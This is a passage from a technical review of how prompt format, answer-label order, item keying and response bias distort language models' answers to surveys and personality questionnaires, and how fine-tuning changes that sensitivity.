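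A strong label preference can hide a weak content preference even after averaging, so nearly even averages do not prove that content had no effect. In the two-option example, if the label bonus rises to 5 and the content margin stays at 0.4, "Agree" has a probability of 0.99 with label A and 0.005 with label B. The average is 0.50, although content alone would give 0.40. Census questions are an extreme case, since most of them ask for facts about a person whom the prompt does not describe, but the researchers found similar patterns in large opinion surveys, where a model could in principle favor an answer for its content.

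### Later surveys

The census experiment covers models that are now several generations old. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) tested nine instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They took 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and asked each model every question 25 times in its original form and 25 times in each of 11 altered forms, for a total of 167,400 answers. They let the models write a reply and extracted the label from the text, which the census study did not do.

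All nine models favoured the end of the list. They chose an answer such as "Very important" more often when it moved from first place to last. The increase ranged from 5% in the least affected model to more than twentyfold in Llama 3.1 8B. The original lists could end with "Don't know", which moved to the top in the reversed version, so part of the change may depend on whether the last option is a refusal or a substantive answer.

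It is also unclear whether position alone causes this effect, because Rupprecht and colleagues describe the reversal inconsistently. In their table's example, each answer keeps its number when the list is reversed, which would isolate position, but in the text they describe renumbering the answers, which would change label and position together.

An answer counted as fully robust if its distribution over the 25 repeats was identical before and after a change. After the reversal, this held for 69% of the questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% for Llama 3.3 70B, 8% for Llama 3.1 8B and none for Llama 3.2 1B. This measure penalises random noise as well as format sensitivity, because a model whose answers vary between repeats will rarely produce exactly the same distribution twice. The smaller models' answers varied more between repeats, so the figures probably overstate how much more format-sensitive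 these models are than the larger ones.

Robustness also fell as the answer scale became longer. The simple model would predict this, because neighbouring options on a long scale differ little in content, but a longer scale also has more options that noise can shift an answer to. Eight of the nine models were least robust when the question was paraphrased and its answers were reversed.

Order also matters in other replications, but they differ in how much it changes the conclusions. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale for half of the samples shifted average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, again toward later options. The paper compared persona prompting with OpinionGPT, a model with fine-tuned adapters (small sets of added weights). The differences between the two were not systematic, so the paper attributes the order effect to the base model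 rather than the adapters. If all variants inherited the order effect equally, it would not be a method factor.

*Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) reports a more favourable result from a test that moved the answer options to new positions but kept each option's label. For most models, the scores before and after the move were highly correlated, although a preference for certain options remained. Both findings can be true because a correlation can stay high while every score shifts by a similar amount.

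The census study found a preference for A, which usually came first, while the later surveys found a preference for the last option. The models, labels and readouts all differed, so these results do not show which of them caused the reversal. Still, researchers cannot assume that all language models have the same fixed label or position bonus. These surveys provide little evidence on whether the bonus differs between variants of the same base model.

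### Measuring a label preference

A-bias depends on content as well as on the label bonus. In the two-option table, the bonus is always 1.0, but A-bias is 0.22 when the content margin is 0.4 and 0.02 when the margin is 4. A variant may therefore have a larger A-bias than its base model because its label bonus for A grew, or because its content margin shrank while the bonus stayed the same.

The option probabilities can separate these two explanations. The difference between the scores of "agree" and "disagree" equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the worked example, this difference is 0.6 when "agree" has label A and −1.4 when it has label B. The midpoint, −0.4, gives the content margin, and half the distance between the two values, 1.0, gives the label bonus. If A is also always first, the 1.0 combines the effects of label and position. The calculation relies on the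 assumption that the terms add up.

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, used two other measures on ten models and 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The first compares a model's average probability for each label with an even split:

BiasScore = ½ × Σ |average probability of label − 1/number of labels|

They also calculated the relative standard deviation (RSD), which measures how much a model's accuracy varies with which label is correct. It is the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across groups of questions that share a correct label, divided by its overall accuracy. A model that usually answers correctly when the answer is "yes" and incorrectly when it is "no" has a high RSD.

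RSD and BiasScore can give conflicting results. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" 0.45 on every question has a BiasScore of only 0.05, but it always answers "yes" if researchers take the more probable option. Instruction tuning and fine-tuning on 16 examples of a task both lowered RSD but often raised BiasScore. Whether fine-tuning reduces label bias therefore depends on the measure.

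Neither measure transfers directly to a personality questionnaire, which has no correct answers. RSD requires them, and Reif and Schwartz use them to balance the questions behind BiasScore. Researchers can get a similar balance on a questionnaire by pairing every answer with every label, as in the census study.

Reif and Schwartz also tested an existing method called contextual calibration. It replaces the question with an empty input such as "N/A", measures the label probabilities, and uses them to correct the answers to real questions. If the three terms added up, the empty input would reveal the label and position terms. But the correction did little to improve accuracy and made label bias considerably worse in instruction-tuned models. This suggests that a model's preference for a label partly depends on the question.

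### How a format change reaches the answer

The simple model treats the label term as given. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, propose an account of how a change in format alters the probabilities in the first place. Each layer of a language model turns the prompt into a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as its input. Two formats of one question produce two hidden states, h₀ and h₁. If they are close together, the change in the log-probability of an answer is approximately

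Δ log P ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient, which shows how steeply the log-probability rises or falls as each number in the hidden state changes. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then gives an upper limit:

|Δ log P| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Within this approximation, a format can change an answer greatly only if it moves the hidden state far or if the answer depends steeply on that state. Because this is only an upper limit, even a large movement can leave the answer unchanged if the answer does not depend on the direction of that movement.

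Liu and Chu calculated both factors for 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gradient shrank from the early layers to the late ones, but the distance between the hidden states grew from nearly 0 to about 70, so the limit rose. In an image-recognition network, by contrast, pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push apart prompts with the same meaning.

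The contrast is weaker than it looks. For the image network, Liu and Chu scaled all vectors to a length of 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors, and part of the growth may only mean that the vectors became longer. They also acknowledge that a linear approximation may introduce errors in such complex functions.

They tested whether format acts through a model's hidden state. While the model processed one version of a prompt, they replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from another version. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in log-probability between versions fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the network, to 1.06 halfway through and to 0.73 at three quarters. The same pattern held in all 11 models. Some reduction is expected from the method itself, since copying everything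 the model had computed at one layer would make all later layers identical. The experiment supports the claim, but it doesn't show why some formats change the hidden state more than others.

An option's log-probability can also change without changing the answer. In the two-option example with a content margin of 4, swapping the labels changes the log-probability of "agree" by about 2, but its probability by only 4 percentage points. The gradient account explains how format can influence the scores, but because of the softmax, that influence often doesn't change a clear preference.

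In Liu and Chu's last analysis, the choice of template explained much more of the variation in the answer's score before the softmax than the choice of question did in 9 of the 11 models. But several templates end right after the last option, without "Answer:" or a request for a letter, so a reply could reasonably begin with a word instead of a letter. Some of the variation may therefore reflect how the reply begins rather than which option the model selects.

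### How much of the sensitivity comes from the readout?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) raise a broader objection to this literature, based on the same problem. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, they argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. One common method picks the option with the highest probability, and another searches the reply for an expected string. Both can miss a correct answer that the model expresses differently. They tested seven models on six sets of questions with 12 prompt templates, and compared these methods with using a second language model to judge whether each written answer was correct.

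The difference was very large for some models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when the researchers scored answers using probabilities. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points when the judge read the written answers. The ranking of the four open models was also much more stable with the judge, and the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

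*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that when a language model is used as a judge, its scores also shift with small changes to its instructions, such as the order of the scoring criteria. Hua and colleagues reduced this concern by showing that a different judge gave similar results and that human raters largely agreed with the original judge. On mathematics problems, carefully written matching rules were about as stable as the judge, so the objection applies to crude scoring, not to every automatic method.

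The human ratings also show some remaining sensitivity to the template. Across all six sets, 73% of the questions were answered either correctly under every template or incorrectly under every template. For Gemma 2, the share was 86% on ARC-Challenge but only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a much harder set of science questions. The simple model predicts this difference if a hard question gives a language model only a small content margin.

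When a model can answer questions well, its accuracy stays stable because the label bonus, though present, rarely changes the outcome, as in the bottom row of the two-option table. We can't infer from this how stable the same model would be on a personality item whose content only weakly favors one answer.

Earlier work that is closer to questionnaires compares ways of reading a model's answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) compares the most probable option at the first token with the answer that instruction-tuned models go on to write. The two often disagreed, especially on sensitive questions that the models were likely to refuse. The first-token answers were also more sensitive to format and favoured particular options more strongly. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), again found written answers more robust, except in a Mistral model whose first-token and written answers matched and were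 about equally robust.

Written answers can also be collected in different ways. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), which describes software for giving questionnaires to language models, distinguishes two of them. In restricted generation, the model can only reply with one of the options. In open generation, it replies freely and a later step classifies the text. Rupprecht and colleagues used a restricted prompt that asked for the label alone.

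The objection applies most directly to the census study and to the measurements by Schwager and colleagues, since both rely on token probabilities. The exact sizes of the effects they measured may not carry over to written answers. Qwen3-14B gave only a small share of probability to invalid replies, but it might still write an answer other than the most probable one. The same problem may also explain part of the accuracy gaps between separators, and Falcon 7B's fall to zero valid answers after an added space depends at least partly on which replies count as valid.

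The objection is much weaker against the order effects reported by Rupprecht and colleagues. They come from written replies, 96% of which contained a valid answer, and the extraction rule made no errors on the sample that the researchers checked by hand. The objection is also much weaker against ChatGPT's scores in the study by Gupta and colleagues, which suggest that it gave much the same numbers whichever end of the scale meant agreement. If a model replies "4" both when 4 means "agree" and when 4 means "disagree", a more generous judge cannot fix the result, because both replies are easy to read and they contradict each other.

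When researchers compare fine-tuned variants of a model, the method of reading answers can itself make prompt format affect the variants' scores differently. Suppose fine-tuning teaches one variant to begin its replies with "I would say" while another still begins with the answer label. A first-token readout would capture the second variant's answer, but for the first variant it would use only the small probability left on the labels, rescaled to add up to one. Their scores could differ on every trait even if both variants went on to write the same answers. Researchers can check for this by reporting, for each variant and format, how much probability falls on valid labels and how often the most probable label matches the written answer.

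## How a response bias enters a trait score

The keying of the items determines how much of a directional response bias ends up in a trait score. In the earlier neuroticism example, the biased model rated one forward-keyed and one reverse-keyed item a point too high, and the two errors cancelled. Many widely used questionnaires have few or no reverse-keyed items, so the errors add up instead. Meyer and colleagues modeled this problem formally and tested their model on 56 language models.

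### Two estimates from two kinds of item

Their model splits each answer into four parts:

answer = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

Keying is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, and the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5 is 3. A positive bias pushes every answer toward the high end of the scale. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, which leaves two equations:

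mean forward answer = trait + bias

mean reverse answer = 2 × midpoint − trait + bias

The trait has opposite signs in the two equations, while the bias has the same sign in both. Subtracting one from the other therefore removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

trait = midpoint + (mean forward answer − mean reverse answer) / 2

bias = (mean forward answer + mean reverse answer) / 2 − midpoint

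If a model's answers to the neuroticism items average 3.0 on the forward-keyed items and 4.0 on the reverse-keyed ones, its trait estimate is 3 + (3.0 − 4.0) / 2 = 2.5 and its bias estimate is (3.0 + 4.0) / 2 − 3 = 0.5. A model that answers 4 to every item gets a trait estimate of 3 and a bias estimate of 1. A trait estimate at the midpoint can therefore mean either that the model's answers describe moderate neuroticism or that the items' content did not affect them.

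### What keying does to the score

Reverse-scoring, which subtracts each reverse-keyed answer from 6, turns that answer into trait − bias on average. A forward-keyed answer stays at trait + bias. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items, the score is

(1 − p) × (trait + bias) + p × (trait − bias) = trait + (1 − 2p) × bias

The table applies this formula to two models with the same trait value, 2.5, and opposite biases.

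| Share of reverse-keyed items (p) | Weight of the bias (1 − 2p) | Score with bias +0.5 | Score with bias −0.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

With only forward-keyed items, the two models seem to differ by a full point in neuroticism. If two of the ten items are reverse-keyed, more than half of that false difference remains. If more than half of the items are reverse-keyed, the weight is negative, so a bias toward high answers lowers the score. Each trait scale has its own share p of reverse-keyed items, so the same bias can shift some trait scores and leave others almost unchanged.

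Scores computed from only the forward-keyed items and only the reverse-keyed items differ by twice the bias. Meyer and colleagues computed both scores for every model on the instruments that allowed it, and the two profiles often differed substantially, even for leading models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. A researcher could therefore make the same model look more or less neurotic just by choosing which items to include.

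### Results from 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO-300, a Big Five questionnaire with 60 items per trait, to 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 proprietary models, all instruction-tuned, and compared them with 20,993 people who had taken it. The models also completed a set of risk-preference measures, including questionnaires and behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries, for which answers from 1,507 people were available. In a choice task, keying depends on which label the risky option has. If that option is B in some problems and A in others, a model that prefers risk has to switch letters, so its answers differ from those of a model that prefers the letter B.

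Together, these measures provided 29 instruments, counting each trait or subscale separately. The Big Five part gives the most direct test of the model, because each of its five scales has 40% to 60% reverse-keyed items. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means should have low reverse means. If they differ mainly in bias, both means should be high or low together. The correlations between the two means were:

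| | 56 language models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

Without the five models that gave the same number to every item, the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74.

The model converts these correlations into shares of variance. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of the forward and reverse means is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. With little noise, dividing by the sum of the two variances gives the correlation, and so

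share of variance due to bias = (1 + correlation) / 2

For neuroticism, this share is (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 84% across models and (1 − 0.82) / 2 = 9% across people. Over the five traits, it ranges from 81% to 90% for models and from 9% to 16% for people.

These percentages describe the answers before reverse-scoring, not the share of bias in the published trait scores. The neuroticism scale has 27 reverse-keyed items out of 60, so bias enters the score with a weight of 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.1, and its variance is multiplied by the square of that weight, 0.01. If bias accounts for 84% of the variance before scoring and trait for 16%, bias makes up about 5% of the variance in the neuroticism score. On a scale with only forward-keyed items, it would make up 84%. Balanced keying removes most of the bias, but it cannot enlarge the remaining differences in trait estimates, which were small because most models'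 estimates lay near the midpoint on all five traits.

### Why consistent answers can come from bias alone

Researchers often defend a questionnaire by showing that its items agree with one another. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha,

α = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items after reverse-scoring. A value near 1 is conventionally taken as evidence that the items measure a single trait. But the items on a forward-keyed scale also correlate if some respondents tend to give high numbers and others low ones.

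The next table compares two imaginary groups of models answering ten items. In one group, bias accounts for 60% of the variance in each answer, noise accounts for the rest, and the trait doesn't vary. In the other, the trait accounts for 60% and there is no bias.

| Share of reverse-keyed items | Average correlation, bias only | Alpha, bias only | Alpha, trait only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
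| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | −0.07 | −1.67 | 0.94 |

With only forward-keyed items, alpha is 0.94 in both groups, so the researcher cannot use it to tell which group they have tested. Reverse-keyed items distinguish the two groups because reverse-scoring turns a bias toward high answers into low scores on half of the items, so pairs of items with opposite keying correlate negatively.

The measured values follow the bias-only pattern closely. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items across models was 0.61, and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was about zero, and alpha was negative for some, reaching −0.52 on one behavioural task. Across all 29 instruments, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and the average inter-item correlation was r = −0.95 for models and −0.41 for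 people.

Meyer and colleagues attribute the human figure, which is also nonzero, to a modest loss of validity that reverse-keyed items may cause in people. They also say that response bias may inflate human reliability on forward-keyed scales. Of the 29 instruments, 21 are scales from just five questionnaires, so the instruments are not independent and the confidence interval for the models, −0.98 to −0.90, is probably too narrow. However, a correlation this strong is unlikely to depend on the exact number of independent instruments.

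*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* uses a questionnaire about behaviour specific to language models, such as unnecessary refusals. All five scales had an alpha of at least 0.93, although about half of the rating items were written with reverse keying. A response bias could still have produced these values because of how the study chose and scored the items. It chose 100 of 240 items for how strongly they loaded on a statistical factor, meaning how closely they varied with a shared pattern in the answers. It then set each item's direction by the sign of that loading. If a factor reflected a preference for high numbers, forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items would load on it with the same sign. The scoring would then count them all in the same direction, and alpha would be high even if the items measured no trait.

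The same study compared the models' self-descriptions with how 151 people rated their behaviour. The average correlation was only 0.09, although the human ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of language-model judges. A model's answers can therefore be very consistent but predict its behaviour poorly. This result doesn't show that response bias causes the mismatch. The study suggests that post-training (the training a model receives after learning to predict text) teaches a model to describe itself coherently as a "helpful assistant", whether or not it behaves like one.

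### Prompting, negation and capability

A preference for one end of the scale might come from one prompt. Meyer and colleagues therefore varied three things on the open models: whether a model saw its earlier answers, whether its answer was read from generated text or from label probabilities, and whether the answer options appeared in their usual or reversed order. These combine into eight conditions. In two more conditions, they showed each model the recorded answers of the 1,507 people step by step and read its probabilities for the next answer. The correlation between keying and consistency lay between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions. It changed by no more than 0.09 when they analysed models above and below 7.5 billion parameters separately.

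The text readout in these tests allowed only valid answers, so neither readout shows what the open models would have written freely. Part of the earlier objection about readouts therefore still applies. For the proprietary models, the researchers extracted answers from ordinary generated text, but they tested those models only with the standard prompt.

Misreading negations is a more specific alternative explanation, but it can account for very little of the result. Reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", and a model that overlooks it, as many did in tests by Shu and colleagues, would agree with both an item and its opposite. This would appear as bias in the decomposition. But when Meyer and colleagues dropped all reverse-keyed items with a negation, the forward–reverse correlations changed by only −0.03 to +0.08. A model could still have trouble with opposites that contain no negation,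 such as "I keep my cool".

Larger open models had slightly less bias, but the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across traits and was never significant. With 46 models, a correlation has to reach about −0.29 to be significant, so the data are compatible with a modest decrease in bias as models get larger.

The ten proprietary models, which included three versions each of Claude and GPT-5.4, had an average absolute bias of 0.23 across the instruments with both kinds of item, compared with 0.48 for the open models. Their typical bias equalled that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Every model was more biased than the average human profile, in which the biases of individual people largely cancel. That profile had a bias of 0.09, and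 the least biased model had 0.15. Meyer and colleagues treat these results as descriptive because there were only ten proprietary models.

### What kind of bias it is

Acquiescence is an obvious candidate. Developers train chat models to be agreeable to users, and this training might make them agree with questionnaire items too. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* provided early evidence of such agreement. It computed an "agree bias" by subtracting the average score on reverse-keyed items from the average on forward-keyed items, after reverse-scoring. This is twice the bias in the equations above. The agree bias was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the biases in our equations would be 0.3 and 0.75, all toward agreement. Among about a million people, the average agree bias was close to zero.

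Those three models were from 2023. In the panel of 56, some models leaned toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end. Meyer and colleagues argue that a general habit of agreeing would have put nearly all of them on the same side. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also finds that some current models strongly favour "yes" and others "no" on yes-or-no reasoning questions.

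*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* concludes instead that models lean toward "no" in English, regardless of what "no" means. It asked five models to classify legal texts and phrased each question in several ways, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Four of the five answered "no" to the "disagree" question more often than they chose "void" when given the options "valid" and "void". But a "no" to the "disagree" question means that the clause is valid, so the number of "void" answers is the wrong baseline.

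The half-sum estimate gives a fairer comparison. A consistent respondent answers "yes" to exactly one of the two questions about each text, so the two rates of "yes" should add up to 100%. In the published counts for English, they add up to between 120% and 130% for four of the five models, which therefore lean toward "yes", and to 98% for GPT-4o. The study is not good evidence for a general bias toward "no", though five models are too few to show how common either direction is, and a yes–no question about a contract differs from a rating scale.

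This decomposition counts social desirability, the tendency to choose answers that make a good impression, as trait rather than bias. A model that gives calm answers because they make a good impression rates "I worry about things" 2 and "I keep my cool" 4. Its trait estimate is 2 and its bias is 0, the same as for a model whose calm answers reflect a real disposition.

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reports a bias toward socially desirable answers in Big Five surveys of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta models. In a more recent study, described in the Nautilus article *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026), seven chatbots rated themselves as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than 70 people did.

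Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measure this tendency directly. Nine models played 50 personas and answered the same items twice, once honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. Their measure is the shift in estimated trait scores between the two sets of answers. The shifts were consistently large with ordinary rating scales and much smaller when the models had to compare two statements of similar desirability.

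If every model's answers were equally biased toward favorable self-descriptions, the average trait estimates would change but the differences between models would not. If the bias were stronger in some models than in others, the decomposition would count the extra variance as trait variance. The 10–19% of variance that it attributes to the trait may therefore include differences in this bias.

The trait estimate may also include differences in how strongly models respond to content, because the equation gives an item's content the same weight for every respondent. If a variant's ratings move toward the middle of the scale, as in the example at the start, its forward mean might fall from 4 to 3.5 and its reverse mean rise from 2 to 2.5. The trait estimate then drops from 4 to 3.5 and the bias estimate stays at 0, although the model may only be responding less strongly to the items' content.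 Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out tendencies toward the midpoint and the extremes, and that estimating them would require a more demanding questionnaire design.

### A stable bias and a format-sensitive one

The equation does not account for how format can change the bias. Suppose one model prefers to agree and another prefers the number 5, and both have a bias of +0.5 when 5 means "very accurate". If the researcher reverses the numbering and then converts the answers back to the original scale, the first model's bias stays at +0.5, but the second's becomes −0.5.

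The ten prompting conditions don't show which kind of model is more common. The correlation between items depends on how much the bias varies across models, and that variation stays the same if every bias changes sign. The strong link between keying and consistency would therefore remain when the answer options were reversed, even if each model's bias flipped. In supplementary analyses, Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was stable in direction and size, most of all within one questionnaire and less between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. This stability across items and instruments is compatible with a bias that changes when the labels do. Reversing the scale on only half of the items might help separate bias from trait, but they did not test this.

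Models can differ in other ways even when the bias is large. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had 10 open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how pleasant or how concrete each word is. Using 74.9 million ratings, they separated each model's general tendency to rate high or low from its deviations on particular words. These word-specific deviations accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for associations with gender. A model's deviations on one quality also helped to predict its deviations on the others, more than other models' deviations did.

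Some of that 16.9% could still come from response style. A model that uses the ends of the scale more than others gives high-rated words higher ratings and low-rated words lower ones, and a single offset per model cannot account for this. Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether the differences persist when the words appear in context and whether they predict any behaviour. Still, their result makes it harder to explain every stable difference between models as a preference for high or low numbers.

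The percentages from the 56 models depend on what counts as a respondent. Each model counted once, in its default state and at temperature zero, and different sizes of one model family counted separately. The panel ranged from models with a billion parameters to the largest commercial systems, and bias explains a larger share of the variance when the models in a panel differ more in bias. Fine-tuned variants of one base model share most of their training, so they may differ less in bias, in trait, or in both, and the 81–90% figure cannot be assumed to apply to them.

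All 56 models had been through post-training, so the study cannot show whether that training created the bias, reduced it or left it unchanged. However, the two estimates require only one respondent's answers, so researchers can compute them for a base model and each of its variants if the questionnaire has enough items keyed in each direction.

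## What fine-tuning does to format sensitivity

A format can create correlations across variants only if fine-tuning leaves the variants reacting to it differently, because a shift that all variants share does not affect the correlations. Variants that are equally sensitive to a format can still react to it in opposite directions. For example, letter labels might lower one variant's agreeableness score by 0.3 and raise another's by 0.3, which changes the difference between their scores by 0.6.

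Many published comparisons cannot show whether fine-tuning changes format sensitivity. Choi (2026) notes in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* that larger models and instruction-tuned models are less sensitive to prompts on average. But this finding comes mostly from comparing different released models, which can also differ in size, architecture and pre-training data. Testing one model before and after a known round of training removes those differences.

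### One task, before and after training

Choi took three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Each training run used 10,000 query-passage pairs and one fixed instruction. Choi then tested the models with ten other instructions for the same task, which GPT-5.5 had drafted and Choi had checked by hand.

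For each query, the model ranked 100 passages by log P(Relevant) − log P(Irrelevant), the same kind of score difference as in the two-option example. Choi rated the rankings with nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results. The sensitivity S is the standard deviation of this rating across the ten test instructions, and the effect of fine-tuning is

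ΔS = S after − S before

One training instruction was a brief question about whether the passage answers the query. Another also explained what does not count as an answer. The table gives S after fine-tuning, averaged over three training runs.

| Qwen3 model | Before | After, brief instruction | After, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 (−71%) | 0.0299 (−67%) |
| 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 (−57%) | 0.0152 (−54%) |
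| 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 (−31%) | 0.0189 (+50%) |

In the two smaller models, sensitivity fell clearly under both instructions. Before training, the 1.7B model's rating ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the instruction. The 8B model was much steadier before training, and neither of its changes was statistically reliable. The 95% confidence interval for ΔS ran from −0.0151 to +0.0032 with the brief instruction and from −0.0073 to +0.0166 with the detailed one.

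The two 8B results differed reliably, by 0.0103 (interval 0.0021 to 0.0173). The difference can be reliable because both changes start from the same value of S, which cancels in the subtraction. It had the same sign in all three training runs. A third training instruction, also more explicit than the brief one, gave almost the same difference from it (0.0106).

This contrast matters more for correlations across variants than the average direction of the change. The two 8B variants had the same base model and training examples, and differed only in the instruction that came with those examples. In Choi's published scores, the variant trained with the brief instruction led by 0.037 on one test instruction, and the variant trained with the detailed instruction led by 0.002 on another. This is a variant-by-format interaction, although the scores measure ranking quality rather than a trait.

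The contrast was not clear in every model. In Gemma 2 9B, the brief instruction again left the model less sensitive than the detailed one, but the interval for the difference included zero. In Mistral 7B, the two instructions had nearly the same effect. Choi warns against treating 8 billion parameters as a general turning point and says three training runs are too few for strong conclusions about how much such runs vary.

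Sensitivity could also fall because a model has learned the task better, even if it hasn't learned to ignore the wording of an instruction. The 1.7B model's average rating rose from 0.37 to 0.52 with the brief instruction. In the simple model of labels and content, a larger content margin makes the same label bonus matter less, and learning the task could have had a similar effect here. This would not explain the 8B model trained with the detailed instruction, whose average rating and estimated sensitivity both rose.

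All of these tests used relevance judgments, which have correct answers, rather than questionnaires. The ranking measure, nDCG@10, also misses a format effect that would matter a great deal on a questionnaire. Suppose a new instruction raises the scores of three passages from 2, 1 and −1 to 4, 3 and 1. The order and nDCG@10 stay the same, but the model's answer is now "Relevant" for all three passages instead of two. On a questionnaire, a uniform push toward one answer would be a directional response bias and could shift many trait scores.

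Choi's second task, judging whether a product matches a shopping query, does count the answers themselves. Training's effect on the 8B model's sensitivity (S), now measured as the standard deviation of its accuracy, depended on how the answers were obtained. When the model wrote its answer, S rose from 0.0121 to 0.0141 after training with one instruction and to 0.0171 with another. When Choi compared the probabilities of the two labels instead, S went from 0.0136 to 0.0119 and 0.0138, respectively. Invalid replies cannot explain the disagreement, because 99.8% of the written answers were valid. The changes are small, though, and Choi reports confidence intervals only for the passage-ranking task.

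### Survey questions with typos

The closest evidence on questionnaires comes from an older paper, *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It tested nine models, including three sizes of Llama 2 and their chat versions, on opinion questions from the Pew Research Center. The chat versions had been through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between replies. Each model answered every version of a question 50 times by choosing a letter.

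The researchers made two kinds of change to the questions. One kind is known to shift people's answers, such as turning a neutral question into "Wouldn't you agree that…?" The other kind, which hardly affects people, consisted of typos, swapped letters and words with scrambled middles, such as "thnik" for "think". For each kind, they measured how much more or less often a model chose particular options, averaged over many questions.

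The chat models reacted less than the base models to many of the changes that shift people's answers, especially changes in wording, but more to typos and scrambled letters. In 29 settings, typos or scrambled letters significantly affected both the base model and its chat version. The effect was larger in the chat version in 23 of them, and 81% larger on average. The same round of training can therefore make a model less sensitive to one change and more sensitive to another, so a single number may not describe a variant's format sensitivity.

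RLHF is a plausible cause, because a Llama 2 model with only instruction tuning showed no clear effect. But that model was trained on different data from the chat versions, so the comparison does not isolate RLHF. The 81% figure excludes every setting where only one of the two models changed significantly.

Scrambling letters may remove some of a question's meaning as well as change its format. People can still read "thnik", but a language model receives different tokens. If a base model spreads its answers almost evenly, as the base models in the census study did, making a question harder to read should change its answers little. A chat model that relies more on the question could change its answers more. A larger reaction to typos would then partly reflect greater reliance on content. Tjuatja and colleagues did not test this explanation.

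Another of their results fits poorly with the simple model of labels and content. If small content margins make answers easy to move, a model should change its answers most on questions where it is uncertain. Tjuatja and colleagues measured uncertainty by how evenly a model's 50 answers were spread over the options. In seven of the nine models, they found no relation between uncertainty and the effect of the changes that shift people's answers. The other two had weak correlations, between 0.2 and 0.5.

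### When instruction tuning raises sensitivity

The Llama 2 chat models went through several stages of training that their developer chose. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) ran the instruction tuning themselves and varied one part of it. They fine-tuned five base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets of 1,000 to 150,000 examples.

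During training, a model adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows when the model gives low probability to the text it should predict. Ordinary instruction tuning counts only the tokens of the reply. Chatterjee and colleagues gave the prompt and the reply separate weights:

loss = λp × prompt loss + λr × reply loss

In this notation, ordinary instruction tuning has λp = 0 and λr = 1. The researchers tried every combination of six values from 0 to 1 for the two weights, except zero for both, which made 525 fine-tuned models in all. They then used an index called POSIX to measure each model's sensitivity to spelling errors, rewordings and changes in prompt format.

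Ordinary instruction tuning produced the least sensitive model in only one of the 15 combinations of base model and dataset. It often made a model more sensitive than its base, as it did for Llama 3 8B with all three datasets. Lowering the weight on the reply consistently reduced sensitivity.

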